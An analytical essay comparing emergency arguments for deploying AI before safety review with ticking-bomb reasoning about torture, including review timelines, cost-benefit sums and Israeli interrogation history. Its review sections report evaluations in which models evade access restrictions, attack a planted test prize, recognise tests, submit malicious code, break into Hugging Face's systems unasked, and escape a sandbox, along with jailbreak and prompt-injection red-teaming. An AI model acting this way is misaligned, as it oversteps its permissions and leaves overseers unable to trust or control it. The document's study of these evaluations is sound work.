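# Emergency arguments for deploying unvetted AI, and how ticking-bomb reasoning misleads

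## The emergency argument and the review it would skip

The ticking-bomb case is a thought experiment from the ethics of torture. The police hold a man who has hidden a bomb in a city. It will go off within hours and kill many people, and only torture will make him reveal its location in time. Should they torture him? The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an early version in 1804, in which a captured criminal knows where a hundred innocent people are suffering. Jean Lartéguy's novel *Les Centurions* (1960), set during the Algerian War, made the bomb version famous. Many people answer yes, at least for the case as described, though critics doubt that real cases are ever so clear-cut.

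An emergency argument for AI is the claim that a crisis justifies deploying an AI system before, or without, its normal safety review. That review consists of the tests, outside checks and approvals the system must pass before a given use. For example, an attack might be spreading through the computers of a country's hospitals. An AI company has trained a model that could probably find the flaw the attackers are using and write a repair, but the testers need three more weeks with it. Someone making the emergency argument would say that the company should deploy the model tonight because patients are dying. The model is unvetted AI because it has not passed review for this use, and it would still be unvetted if it had passed for another use, such as helping office workers with their email.

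Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The crisis is real and imminent.
2. This system would help.
3. Nothing that has already passed review would do.
4. Review would outlast the time left.
5. The system will not cause greater harm than it prevents.
6. The exception will stay confined to this case.

Most of these have a counterpart in the torture story. There is a bomb, the captive knows where it is, nobody else can supply the answer, and there is no time for slower methods. The comparison is weakest on harm. An interrogator knows roughly what torture does to a person, but a company with a half-tested model does not know what the model might do, and the review is the main way to find out. Anyone who claims that the system will not cause greater harm is therefore predicting the results of unfinished tests.

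A defender of the argument need not be certain of all six premises, and it would be unfair to demand it. With enough lives at stake a gamble can be reasonable. But the gamble does call for a comparison. Let L be the harm that the crisis does during the wait and that the system would have prevented. Let p be the chance that the system has a dangerous fault, d the chance that review would catch the fault in time to fix it, and H the harm the fault would otherwise do. Let C be the cost of having made an exception, as it shows up in later cases. Using the system at once is better when

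L > p × d × H + C

As an invented example, suppose the three-week wait would lead to 200 deaths, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous fault that would kill 10,000 people. If review would catch the fault half the time, skipping it would lead to 250 more deaths on average, and the company should wait even if the exception sets no precedent. If review would catch it only one time in five, that average falls to 100, and the company should go ahead unless C is large. Awkwardly, the case for skipping review gets stronger as the review gets worse. The decision therefore depends a good deal on what reviewers can find, and how fast.

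### What safety review consists of in 2026

There is no single review procedure for AI systems. In the United States, developers of general-purpose models run their own tests and decide whether to involve outsiders. Weapons and medical products fall under older, more binding rules.

Capability tests measure what a system can do, especially whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into protected computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested GPT-6 Astra, released that September, for hacking skill. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into the training data, staff built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public only that summer. While working through it, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists then directed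 it to attack a hardened browser, where it broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its own rules, and delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. In the hospital story, results like these would support the claim that the system would help, but they would also show how much damage it could do in the wrong hands.

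Alignment tests measure whether a system stays within the limits its operators set when breaking them would help it finish the job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, contains several. In one, testers took extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a second prize in the surrounding test equipment, where the model was not supposed to look. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted prize in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. In another test, the model met an access restriction during office work. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

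OpenAI cautions that a clean result on such tests does not establish that the model will respect limits in other settings. Astra also often recognises when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" in either direction, according to the newsletter Transformer. So d may be fairly low for this kind of fault, and it is not clear that more days of the same testing would raise it.

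Internal testing can still stop a release. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Someone in a crisis would want a persistent tool, so they could easily mistake this fault for a virtue.

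Red-teaming means paying people, or running other AI systems, to make a system fail. It is good at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injection attacks. OpenAI reports that attackers given 15 tries per scenario got through an estimated 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

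Some red-teaming takes very little time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak that unlocked GPT-5.5's hacking abilities generally, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. A fault found within hours may therefore need a second round of checking after the repair, and estimates of review time should include that round. Other red-teaming takes much longer. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went through more than 1,000 hours of external red-teaming, as well as a bug bounty, which pays members of the public for faults they find. A team of 25 people can put in 1,000 hours within a working week, so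 more money and staff can shorten this part of a review in a way that they cannot shorten a clinical trial, for example.

In outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer run the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, argues for this in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It says that internal teams know their systems best, but outsiders bring independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. Besides Apollo and AISI, the main evaluators include the research organisation METR and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, long known as CAISI and now as CAISSI. The centre's independence is in some doubt because its staff have been reporting informally to a White House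 office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

These evaluators usually get days or a few weeks. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from published reports with an AI model's help and some spot checks.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
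| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many releases have no published figure, so the typical window may be longer or shorter than these. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also puts the longest continuous outside access before GPT-5's release at between two and three weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks, which is longer than any window in the table. Windows seem to be getting shorter. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days where they used to get weeks, often through a connection shared with other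 testers that cuts them off once they reach a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said this happens because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

When the outside part of a review takes a week, the claim that review would take longer than the time left is true only in very short emergencies.

Military test and evaluation takes longer, commonly months or years. In the United States, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification, and then ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions in operational testing. This second stage can expose failures that laboratory tests would miss, such as a sensor that malfunctions in dust or a display that a tired operator misreads. US law limits a major weapons programme to low-rate production until its initial operational testing is complete. A 2023 Pentagon directive also requires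 senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

Regulatory approval is the only kind of review in which someone other than the developer or buyer can reject the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, treats AI software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. It aims to decide within 90 days on a product that resembles one already on the market, and within 150 days on a new type of low or moderate risk, not counting days spent waiting for the company's answers. Its reviewers check whether the evidence supports the maker's claims about the product in the patients it is meant for.

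General-purpose models face nothing comparable in the United States. The government asks developers of the models with the strongest hacking skills for up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The request is part of a voluntary framework that the White House has not published, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some in industry want government review to be quicker. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has asked for "a few days or a few weeks", as quoted in carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*.

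### Four ways of departing from review

"We cannot wait for the review" may be a plea to skip the review, to shorten it, to release the system to a few users, or to use a reviewed system for something the review didn't cover. People often confuse these requests, although their risks are quite different.

A developer can skip part of a review without skipping all of it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK's AISI pre-release access for testing, although it did give access to similar US organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. How much such an omission matters depends on what the missing tester tends to find. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that during AISI's test of the previous version, Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious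 code to a real software project, but a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm.

Shortening a review keeps some of its protection, possibly much of it, because the first hours of testing can be very productive. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours. A crisis that leaves one day leaves time for that, so anyone who wants to skip review altogether has to show that even a one-day review would not fit, which is much harder than showing that a full review would not. But some tests may not be possible in a day, such as those of how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 for some days before its launch and declined to give any formal assessment, because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

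A company can release a model to a few users and still review it fully, and companies now do this routinely. Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone, has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted people and organisations, has looser ones. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. In the hospital story a limited release looks attractive because the job may need only a few dozen defenders.

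However, restricting a system to a short list of users mostly guards against misuse, and does much less about a system that oversteps its instructions. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during safety testing, though no customer had asked them to. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm" and that testing should start during training. eWeek also reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the figure does not predict real-world behaviour, but vetting customers would not change the figure.

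Moving a reviewed system to a new use is the easiest departure to overlook, because its advocates can truthfully say that the system has passed its tests. But results from tests of one use may not hold for another. An assistant that has passed every test for summarising patients' charts is still unvetted for deciding which patient gets the last ventilator. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra to estimate how often the model would misbehave, and cautioned that the results were more useful as a signal about internal use than as a measure of safety outside the company, where people ask for different things. The FDA is similarly cautious. It clears a device for a stated purpose, and a maker who wants to sell it for a substantially different one generally has to apply again. Crises make untested uses especially likely, since hardly anyone will have tested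 a system for an event that nobody foresaw.

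## What ticking-bomb cases leave out, and what their defenders reply

Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about what follows from agreeing that torture would be justified in a ticking-bomb case. The philosopher Henry Shue described a version with a nuclear device hidden in Paris in a 1978 article, and later became one of the best-known critics of such cases.

Shue objects that ticking-bomb cases improve on reality in two ways. They add convenient features (idealization), such as certainty that the captive knows where the bomb is, and remove inconvenient ones (abstraction), such as the training that torturers need. "Idealization adds sparkle, abstraction removes dirt," Shue writes, in a passage that Mayerfeld (2008) quotes in *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture*. The same objection applies to the story of the hospitals under attack. It generously assumes that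 a half-tested model could probably find the flaw, and it leaves out the second company that asks for the same treatment a week later.

It helps to distinguish these two problems because they need different fixes. An argument that assumes too much certainty can be corrected by using probabilities, but one that leaves out the institution has to be corrected by asking what else that institution will do.

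### How much anyone knows in time

In *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele lists the assumptions behind the ticking-bomb story. A bomb certainly or almost certainly exists. The captive knows where it is, and perhaps nobody else does. What he says under torture will be true and will come in time to be useful. The person deciding whether to torture him is alone with him, and no police force, government or rulebook is involved.

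In a ticking-bomb case, the interrogator knows almost everything about the plot except the one fact that the captive can supply. Scheppele thinks real interrogators are far more likely to have vague and general information, and may then be tempted to torture someone just to learn whether there is a threat at all.

Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, offers some less tidy cases. Suppose the authorities think that one of fifty prisoners might know where a wanted man is hiding, but they can't tell which one. Should they torture all fifty? Or suppose torture offers a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand lives, an average of ten. May they torture up to nine people for that chance? Luban objects to settling such questions by calculation, however careful, because he worries that people who do so will find they can justify anything, including torturing a suspect's child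 in front of him.

Real successes tend to look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. Supporters of torture often cite a 1995 case in which police in the Philippines tortured a bomb-maker for weeks and he revealed a plot to blow up eleven airliners. But Luban points out that the police had heard only of possible threats against the Pope when they began, and that they came close to killing the man before he talked. They did not know about the airliner plot, so discovering it cannot have justified their decision. Mayerfeld adds that the police had also seized computer files from the man's apartment that revealed the same plot, so although the emergency was real and torture worked, it was not the only way to uncover the plot.

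Mayerfeld argues that stories of successful torture usually come from officials with an interest in showing that their methods work, who pick them from a much larger number of interrogations. Interrogators probably had no better grounds for torturing the captive who knew something than for torturing the others, who had nothing to tell, but readers assume from the outcome that the interrogators knew this all along. Mayerfeld could find no verified ticking-bomb case in the history of counter-terrorist campaigns. A company that stopped an attack with an unvetted model would have a similar success story, but it would be hard to judge its decision to deploy the model without also knowing how other unvetted models had turned out.

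Mayerfeld argues that an interrogator would need to be completely sure before torturing a captive, at least that the captive took part in the attack and is withholding information that would stop it. He means as sure as he is that Helsinki lies north of Athens. Courts require only proof beyond reasonable doubt, and they convict some innocent people even after fair trials. Mayerfeld thinks a standard that allows such mistakes is too weak for torture. A ticking bomb also leaves no time for a fair trial.

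Defenders of the story reply that this standard would forbid far more than torture. McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, observes that people who use force to defend themselves or others can never be certain that their target is a threat, or is to blame for it. If uncertainty ruled out torture in every case, it would rule out defensive killing too. McMahan accepts that the risk of a mistake is generally much greater with torture, but regards this as a difference of degree.

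Steinhoff (2006) argues in *Torture* that bodyguards should shoot a man who aims what looks like a gun at a head of state if nothing else will reliably stop him, even though they can't know whether it is a water pistol. In reply to people who say that torture seldom works, Steinhoff imagines someone under attack whose only available weapon is a gun that stops an attacker at once in just one shot out of a million. Every other shot causes the attacker unbearable pain, but only after ten seconds, which is too late to help the victim. Steinhoff sees no reason why the victim should hold fire for the attacker's benefit.

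McMahan and Steinhoff seem to be right that requiring full certainty would rule out too much, since hardly any decision made in a hurry could meet that standard. But the gun example works only because all the useless shots hit a guilty person. If they hit passers-by, a one-in-a-million chance of success would be a very poor reason to keep firing.

Both philosophers rest their case on guilt. McMahan imagines a captured terrorist who has ordered his followers to torture one innocent person somewhere, and who will reveal the place only under torture more severe than the victim's. McMahan thinks it could still be permissible to torture him. Since this would increase the total amount of suffering, the reason must be that the terrorist is responsible for somebody having to suffer, so in fairness it should be him. Steinhoff borrows a similar case from the philosopher Phillip Montague, in which a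 doctor who wants a heart patient dead swallows the patient's pacemaker. Surgeons can recover it in time only by an operation that will kill the doctor. If either the doctor or the patient has to die, it should be the doctor, who caused the problem.

On this view, which philosophers call the liability view, a captive may be tortured only if he is guilty and the torture is necessary to save someone. Mayerfeld fears that in practice people will treat meeting one condition as enough. Once they hear that the captive is a terrorist, they lose interest in evidence that torture produces false information or makes new enemies. If they are frightened enough, they stop asking whether he is guilty.

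### One act or a standing practice

Luban's other main objection is about who does the torturing. In the story, officials who would never normally torture anyone make a single desperate decision. Real interrogators work under policies, guidelines and directives, so the policy is what should be judged. That raises questions the story leaves out, such as who will teach the techniques, whether there will be research grants for better ones, and whether doctors will specialise in keeping prisoners alive until they talk. Luban calls this the normalization of torture, and thinks that talk of emergencies distracts people from it.

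Shue writes that "torture is an institution", and Mayerfeld explains how it grows. Effective torturers need training and official backing. Once trained, they want to use their skills, and their colleagues and political superiors expect results, so the practice spreads to captives who know nothing about any bomb. Even if one case did match the ticking-bomb story, officials would treat it as a precedent for cases that matched it less well.

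This can happen without wicked people at the top. Luban notes that the official who agonises over whether a case qualifies is usually not the person in the room with the prisoner. The sociologist Robert Jackall says that in most organisations, superiors push the details down to subordinates, partly to avoid knowing about them. The interrogator never hears the official's doubts, only that the old limits no longer apply, and he judges his conduct against what he sees around him.

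The same could happen in an AI company. Even if the chief executive agonized over deploying a model for the hospitals, the engineers would learn that a launch can go ahead without the testers' approval, and so would the next manager with an urgent deadline.

Steinhoff later disputed that a single exception has such effects, citing a German case from 1988 that Gregory Fried describes in *On the Ethics of Torture*, a review of Steinhoff's 2013 book of the same name. Police had caught a kidnapper who would not say where he had hidden a child. They beat him until he told them, and they found the child alive in a wooden box. Germany did not go on to torture people generally, so the case is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that one exception must corrupt a whole country.

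Fried accepts the case but doubts that it can reassure anyone about terrorism or war. Kidnappers with a hidden, living victim are rare, and Germany had been at peace for decades. In a war, many captives have information that could save lives, from field officers who know of the next attack to scientists who know how a weapon works. If having such information makes an aggressor liable to torture, there could be thousands of people to torture, and it is hard to imagine an army doing that without making it routine. So whether an exception spreads may depend less on how carefully it is worded than on how many people can plausibly claim to be covered by it. That is a problem for the hospital story, because criminals attack hospital computers quite often.

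Another kidnapping in Fried's review, the Daschner case, ended differently. The German police had the kidnapper, and when they threatened him with torture, he told them accurately where the child was. But unknown to the police, he had already killed the child, so there was no one left to save.

The lawyer Alan Dershowitz thinks governments can legalize torture and still control it. His best-known proposal would require interrogators to get a judge's warrant. He argues that officials will torture in emergencies whatever the law says, so it is better that they do it openly, where someone is accountable. To answer the fear of a slippery slope, he suggests a clear limit, such as torturing only convicted terrorists who know of a massive future attack, have immunity from prosecution for what they reveal, and still refuse to talk.

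Steinhoff believes that torture is sometimes right, but he objects that Dershowitz offers only a personal belief and two examples for a proposal grave enough to need evidence. He adds that a convicted terrorist will hardly ever be a ticking-bomb terrorist, because a proper trial takes so long that the bomb would need a fuse of months or years. More generally, the more carefully a procedure establishes that an emergency is genuine, the more likely it is to outlast the emergency. This problem may be less severe for AI, since a competent outsider can probably confirm within hours that a hospital network is down. Confirming that an untested model will help, and that nothing else would, is likely to take longer.

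Steinhoff and McMahan both oppose giving anyone standing permission to torture. Steinhoff argues that genuine ticking-bomb cases are too rare to need it. A police officer who faces one will probably act anyway, and a court can excuse him or reduce his sentence afterwards. Following the historian John Langbein, Steinhoff also warns that permission given in advance would create a group of people with an interest in keeping torture going. McMahan wants the law to ban torture absolutely, because people have nearly always used it against the innocent and for unjust ends, and deterring them matters more than protecting the rare official who is justified. McMahan is inclined to deny even that official a full defence of necessity, leaving him to hope for leniency.

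Fried, who opposes torture, ends up quite close to them. He would let an official seek pardon after torturing someone but would never authorize it in advance. The dispute over the ticking bomb is therefore mostly about whether torture could ever be right, and only Dershowitz disagrees with the others about what governments should do.

### What a yes commits anyone to

Scheppele describes the ticking-bomb story as a wedge. A listener who would torture in that one case can no longer say "never", and the conversation turns to how serious a threat has to be to justify torture. Luban says that only "haggling about the price" is left, and compares the trick to getting a vegetarian to eat one little oyster.

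From there it is easy to move on to weaker cases. Someone may say that a terrorist organisation is itself a ticking bomb because it aims to kill civilians, so torture is justified for anything that might help defeat it. Luban replies that the same could be said of any wartime enemy whose weapons threaten civilians. Governments have used the story in this way. Scheppele's examples include General Albano Jorge Harguindeguy, a leading figure in Argentina's "dirty war" against opponents of its military regime. He justified the regime's torture by asking about a bomb set to explode in ten or twenty minutes in an apartment building with two hundred residents. Scheppele knows of only one writer, the American lawyer Charles Black, who used the story without ending up justifying torture in at least some cases.

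Some evidence suggests that approval of the ticking-bomb story does not carry over to approval of a policy. Luban quotes Dershowitz as saying that nearly everyone in his audiences after September 2001 raised a hand when he asked whether they would support nonlethal torture in a ticking-bomb case. Scheppele reports a January 2005 Gallup poll that asked 1,008 American adults about government practice instead. In that poll, 59 per cent would not approve of torture even for known terrorists who knew details of future attacks on the United States. When the pollsters described particular methods, 82 per cent said it was wrong to force prisoners' heads underwater until they thought they were drowning, and 48 per cent said it was wrong to keep them awake for several days.

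This is only suggestive. People who go to hear Dershowitz are not a random sample, people in a lecture hall tend to raise their hands when others do, and the public mood had changed by 2005. But the difference is large and in the direction the critics would predict.

Defenders of the ticking-bomb story say that critics misunderstand its purpose. *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?*, a short post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, concedes that the story's certainty is artificial and that the story leaves out the spread of torture and the damage to institutions. But it argues that the question is whether torture is permissible in the imagined case, so anyone who substitutes a more realistic case is answering a different question. According to the post, the proper challenge is to make the imagined case informative about real ones. Someone could try to find a real case with all the stipulated features,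 or to argue from the imagined case to less perfect ones. The post refers readers to the philosopher Fritz Allhoff's book for a fuller discussion.

McMahan defends the method by comparing it to an experiment. Historical cases contain many irrelevant details that sway people's judgement. An invented case can hold everything fixed except the feature under test, as philosophers do when they ask whether to divert a runaway trolley. McMahan thinks the bomb story is more realistic than most such inventions. It shows that most people are not absolutists about torture, just as they are not about killing. Opponents of torture who deny this will seem naive to the people they need to persuade.

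Fried grants that extreme thought experiments can test a principle, but thinks they are a bad way to train judgement. He reports that a delegation from the military academy at West Point visited the makers of *24*, a television series whose hero tortures suspects against the clock. They went because the programme had convinced so many cadets that torture was justified. People form habits from the examples they return to, and returning to one that almost never occurs may give them the wrong habits.

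McMahan is persuasive that the ticking-bomb story is a reasonable way to test the claim that torture is always wrong, and it does count against that claim. But we can't learn from it how often the exception will arise or how much harm allowing it will do. The story matters even less for AI, because few people believe that a company must never deploy a system before its review is complete. Getting a safety engineer to agree that an unvetted model should be used to stop an asteroid therefore establishes little. The discussion of AI starts with the question of when exceptions are justified, so it is worth looking at how to answer that question properly.

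### The sum for one case and the sum for a rule

The earlier inequality left out any doubt about whether the system would help. To include it, let S be the size of the loss that the crisis threatens, and let q be the amount by which deploying now, rather than after review, raises the chance of averting it. The other side stays as it was: the average harm that review would have prevented, plus the cost C of the precedent. Skip review only if

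q × S > p × d × H + C

The following numbers are invented. In a genuine emergency, a company will save 10,000 lives by deploying an unvetted model immediately. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a fault that review would have caught and that will kill 20,000 people. Skipping review therefore causes 1,000 deaths on average, so if the decision has no other effects, deploying the model saves a net 9,000 lives on average.

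Now suppose the decision becomes a rule that people invoke 20 times, and only one case is genuine. In the other 19, someone has exaggerated the crisis, the model doesn't help, or a reviewed system would have done just as well. The company takes the same gamble each time, so the rule saves 10,000 lives and loses 20,000.

| Times people invoke the rule | Genuine emergencies | Lives saved | Average lives lost to faults |
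|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

With these numbers, the rule's benefits equal its harms when one case in ten is genuine. This arithmetic illustrates Luban's objection. The single act and the rule can have opposite results even though every fact about the act stays the same.

The sum also gives a value for C. If the first exception causes all 19 false alarms, C is 19,000 and the original decision fails the test, since 10,000 is less than 1,000 + 19,000. But a defender can reasonably ask how many of the 19 would have happened anyway. If the precedent causes only six, C falls to 6,000 and the company should go ahead. The break-even number is nine. Steinhoff's German kidnapping is evidence that the number can be close to zero, but Fried replies that it will be much larger wherever many people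 can claim the exception. So C is partly an empirical matter, and the history of other emergency exceptions is probably the best guide to it.

One genuine case in twenty is not a low estimate by the standards of torture. Mayerfeld cites the political scientist Darius Rejali, who calculated conservatively that in the Battle of Algiers French forces tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every operative of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. Many of those operatives presumably knew nothing about an imminent bomb. A higher share of AI emergencies may well be genuine, because an epidemic or a cyberattack leaves evidence that outsiders can check, but anyone who relies on a better ratio should have to demonstrate it.

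The sum helps the defenders in one respect, because it shows that an emergency argument can survive several doubtful premises, though critics sometimes write as if it couldn't. If each of the six premises has a 0.8 chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. In the invented example, the argument needs a chance of only about 0.1. Even if the model saves nobody unless every premise holds, deploying it would save about 2,600 lives on average and lose 1,000. The joint chance falls to about 0.1 only when the chance for each premise falls to about 0.68.

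This test is even slightly unfair to the argument, because two of the premises, that the system will do no greater harm and that the exception will stay confined, concern harms that the inequality already counts separately. If the other four premises each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all four hold is about 0.41. So uncertainty alone does not defeat the emergency argument, just as McMahan and Steinhoff said of defensive force.

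The gap between 0.8 and 0.68 is small, however, and frightened people estimate poorly. Mayerfeld quotes the legal scholars David Cole and Jules Lobel, who draw on research showing that people overestimate vivid, emotional risks such as terrorist attacks and underestimate harms that are abstract, statistical and delayed. In the hospital story, the patients are vivid, while an undiscovered fault in a model is abstract and the harm from setting a precedent may not appear for years. A decision-maker who is only slightly too confident about each premise could easily mistake a bad case for a good one.

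Very large stakes create a further problem. If the crisis threatened a million lives instead of 10,000, all else equal, the break-even point would fall from one genuine case in ten to one in a thousand. Hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, especially in a hurry. People who want an exception thus have a reason to describe the stakes as enormous, since that lowers the standard of evidence they have to meet. This makes Luban's distaste for running the numbers look more sensible than it did at first, although the fault may be less in the arithmetic than in the inputs, which tend to be bad in a crisis. A reader of such a calculation would want to know who supplied the figures, and whether that person was as generous in estimating H as in estimating S.

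### Where torture is a poor guide to AI

The case for an absolute ban on torture depends on what torture does to its victim. Shue stresses that it is an attack on a defenceless person. The philosopher David Sussman argues that it turns a person's own feelings against him, so that he feels helpless and yet complicit in his own violation. Steinhoff disputes both points, arguing that artillery kills soldiers who cannot hit back and that an armed robber also uses the victim's fear against the victim. Whoever is right about torture, a company that skips a safety review does nothing like this to anyone. It exposes people to a risk, as an ambulance driver does by going through a red light, and societies routinely allow such risks for a good enough reason. An absolute ban therefore does not carry over to skipping a review, and neither does Mayerfeld's demand for full certainty, which was meant to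 protect innocent people from torture.

But the best defence of torture does not apply to unvetted AI either. McMahan and Steinhoff both rely on the guilt of the man who planted the bomb, and the people harmed by an unvetted AI system need not be guilty of anything. If the model sent to rescue the hospitals damages a water company's computers instead, the people who lose their water have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm. A defender of the emergency argument has to rely on what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, which holds that harming innocent people is justified because it prevents something much worse.

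McMahan points out that this kind of justification requires a substantial difference between the two harms. It would not permit torturing one innocent person for 100 minutes to spare another innocent person 101 minutes of torture. The margin for AI can be smaller, because imposing a risk is easier to justify than deliberately injuring someone. But barely satisfying the inequality still seems insufficient when one group gets the benefit and another bears the risk. A narrow margin matters less when they are the same people, especially if they can be asked. The patients in the hospitals, for example, might gladly accept an untested repair to the hospitals' own machines.

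The criticism about practices holds up best of the objections to the ticking-bomb story, though it needs some adjustment for AI. A country that decides to torture has to create an institution for it. An AI company already has the model, the computers and the staff, so an emergency exception adds only a person with the power to waive review and colleagues who have seen it waived. That might make the exception less harmful. But it could also spread faster, because Luban's torturers have to learn to overcome their revulsion at causing pain, while most people feel no revulsion about cancelling a test.

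The warning about hindsight also holds, since a release that ended well may still have been a reckless decision. But AI cases are easier to review, because testers can finish their work after the emergency and find out whether the model had the feared fault. No one can check in the same way what a tortured prisoner would have told a patient interrogator.

Another difference is that a decent government would not test torture methods in advance in case of a bomb, but it could have AI systems reviewed in advance for the emergencies it expects. If nobody has tested any model for repairing hospital software, the lack of time is partly the result of earlier choices. That may not weaken the case for acting tonight, when patients are dying, but it does weaken the case for a standing exception, because the same officials could arrange to have a reviewed system ready next time.

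Finally, a mistake with AI can be much larger than a mistake with one prisoner, because every copy of a model has the same faults. If the 20 uses in the invented example all involved the same model, they would succeed or fail together. The average loss would still be 20,000 lives, but with a 95 per cent chance of losing nobody and a 5 per cent chance of losing 400,000 people, unless someone noticed the first disaster and stopped the rest. Whether they could stop it depends on how the company released the model. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own computers, although it cannot undo what the model has already done. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone may have a copy and the company cannot recall them all. An emergency release on the company's own servers, for a fixed period and with someone watching, is therefore much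 easier to defend than publishing the weights.

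## Interrogation in Israel and the United States: exceptions that became practice

Israel and the United States both let interrogators use force in what officials regarded as emergencies, and official investigators later examined how interrogators had used that permission. Their findings test Luban's argument that torture is a practice, not a single desperate act. An exception can loosen if interrogators act on weaker evidence or to prevent a more distant attack, if more junior people make the decision, or if force is used on more prisoners.

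### Israel before 1999

The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, used force on suspects long before anyone gave a public legal justification for it. In 1987 the government appointed a commission under Moshe Landau, a retired Supreme Court judge, to examine the service's methods. JTA's *Report Finds Shin Bet Used Coercion to Extract Confessions* reported that the commission opposed prosecuting the interrogators. It thought that trials would wreak havoc in the service and that the interrogators could plead they were fighting terrorism.

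The Landau Commission relied on necessity, a defence in criminal law for someone who breaks the law to prevent a worse harm. *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* (1987) said that interrogators should normally keep to psychological pressure and trickery, but that if these failed, "a moderate degree of physical coercion cannot be avoided". A secret second part listed the permitted methods and the rank of officer who could approve them.

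Even this first version was looser than the ticking-bomb story, because the commission said necessity covered attacks that were not yet imminent, as long as they were likely to happen at any moment. The legal scholar Kremnitzer (1989), in *The Landau Commission Report*, noted that the commission's conclusion applied to the future as well as the past, so the reasoning that excused earlier interrogators also gave permission to later ones.

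The first Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began less than two months later. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Summary of the Report of the Review regarding Interrogations* (2000) covers interrogations under the new limits between 1988 and 1992. The Comptroller, who audits the Israeli government, looked mainly at the interrogation centre in Gaza, where veteran interrogators knowingly broke the rules, severely and systematically. Some also lied to the courts and to their superiors, as interrogators had done before 1987.

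The service's senior managers made things worse by approving methods that were not on the commission's list and removing conditions it had attached to others. The Comptroller wrote that if the rules were unworkable, the managers should have asked ministers or parliament to change them. Instead, they tolerated the breaches.

The human rights organisation B'Tselem (1992) described interviews with 41 detainees, none of whom the authorities suspected of the kind of terrorism the commission had in mind. Lawyers and rights groups had supplied the names, so the sample cannot show what share of all detainees were in that position. In a later report, *Routine Torture*, Ginbar (1998) used official sources, lawyers and rights groups to estimate that the Shin Bet interrogated 1,000 to 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85 per cent of them, or at least 850.

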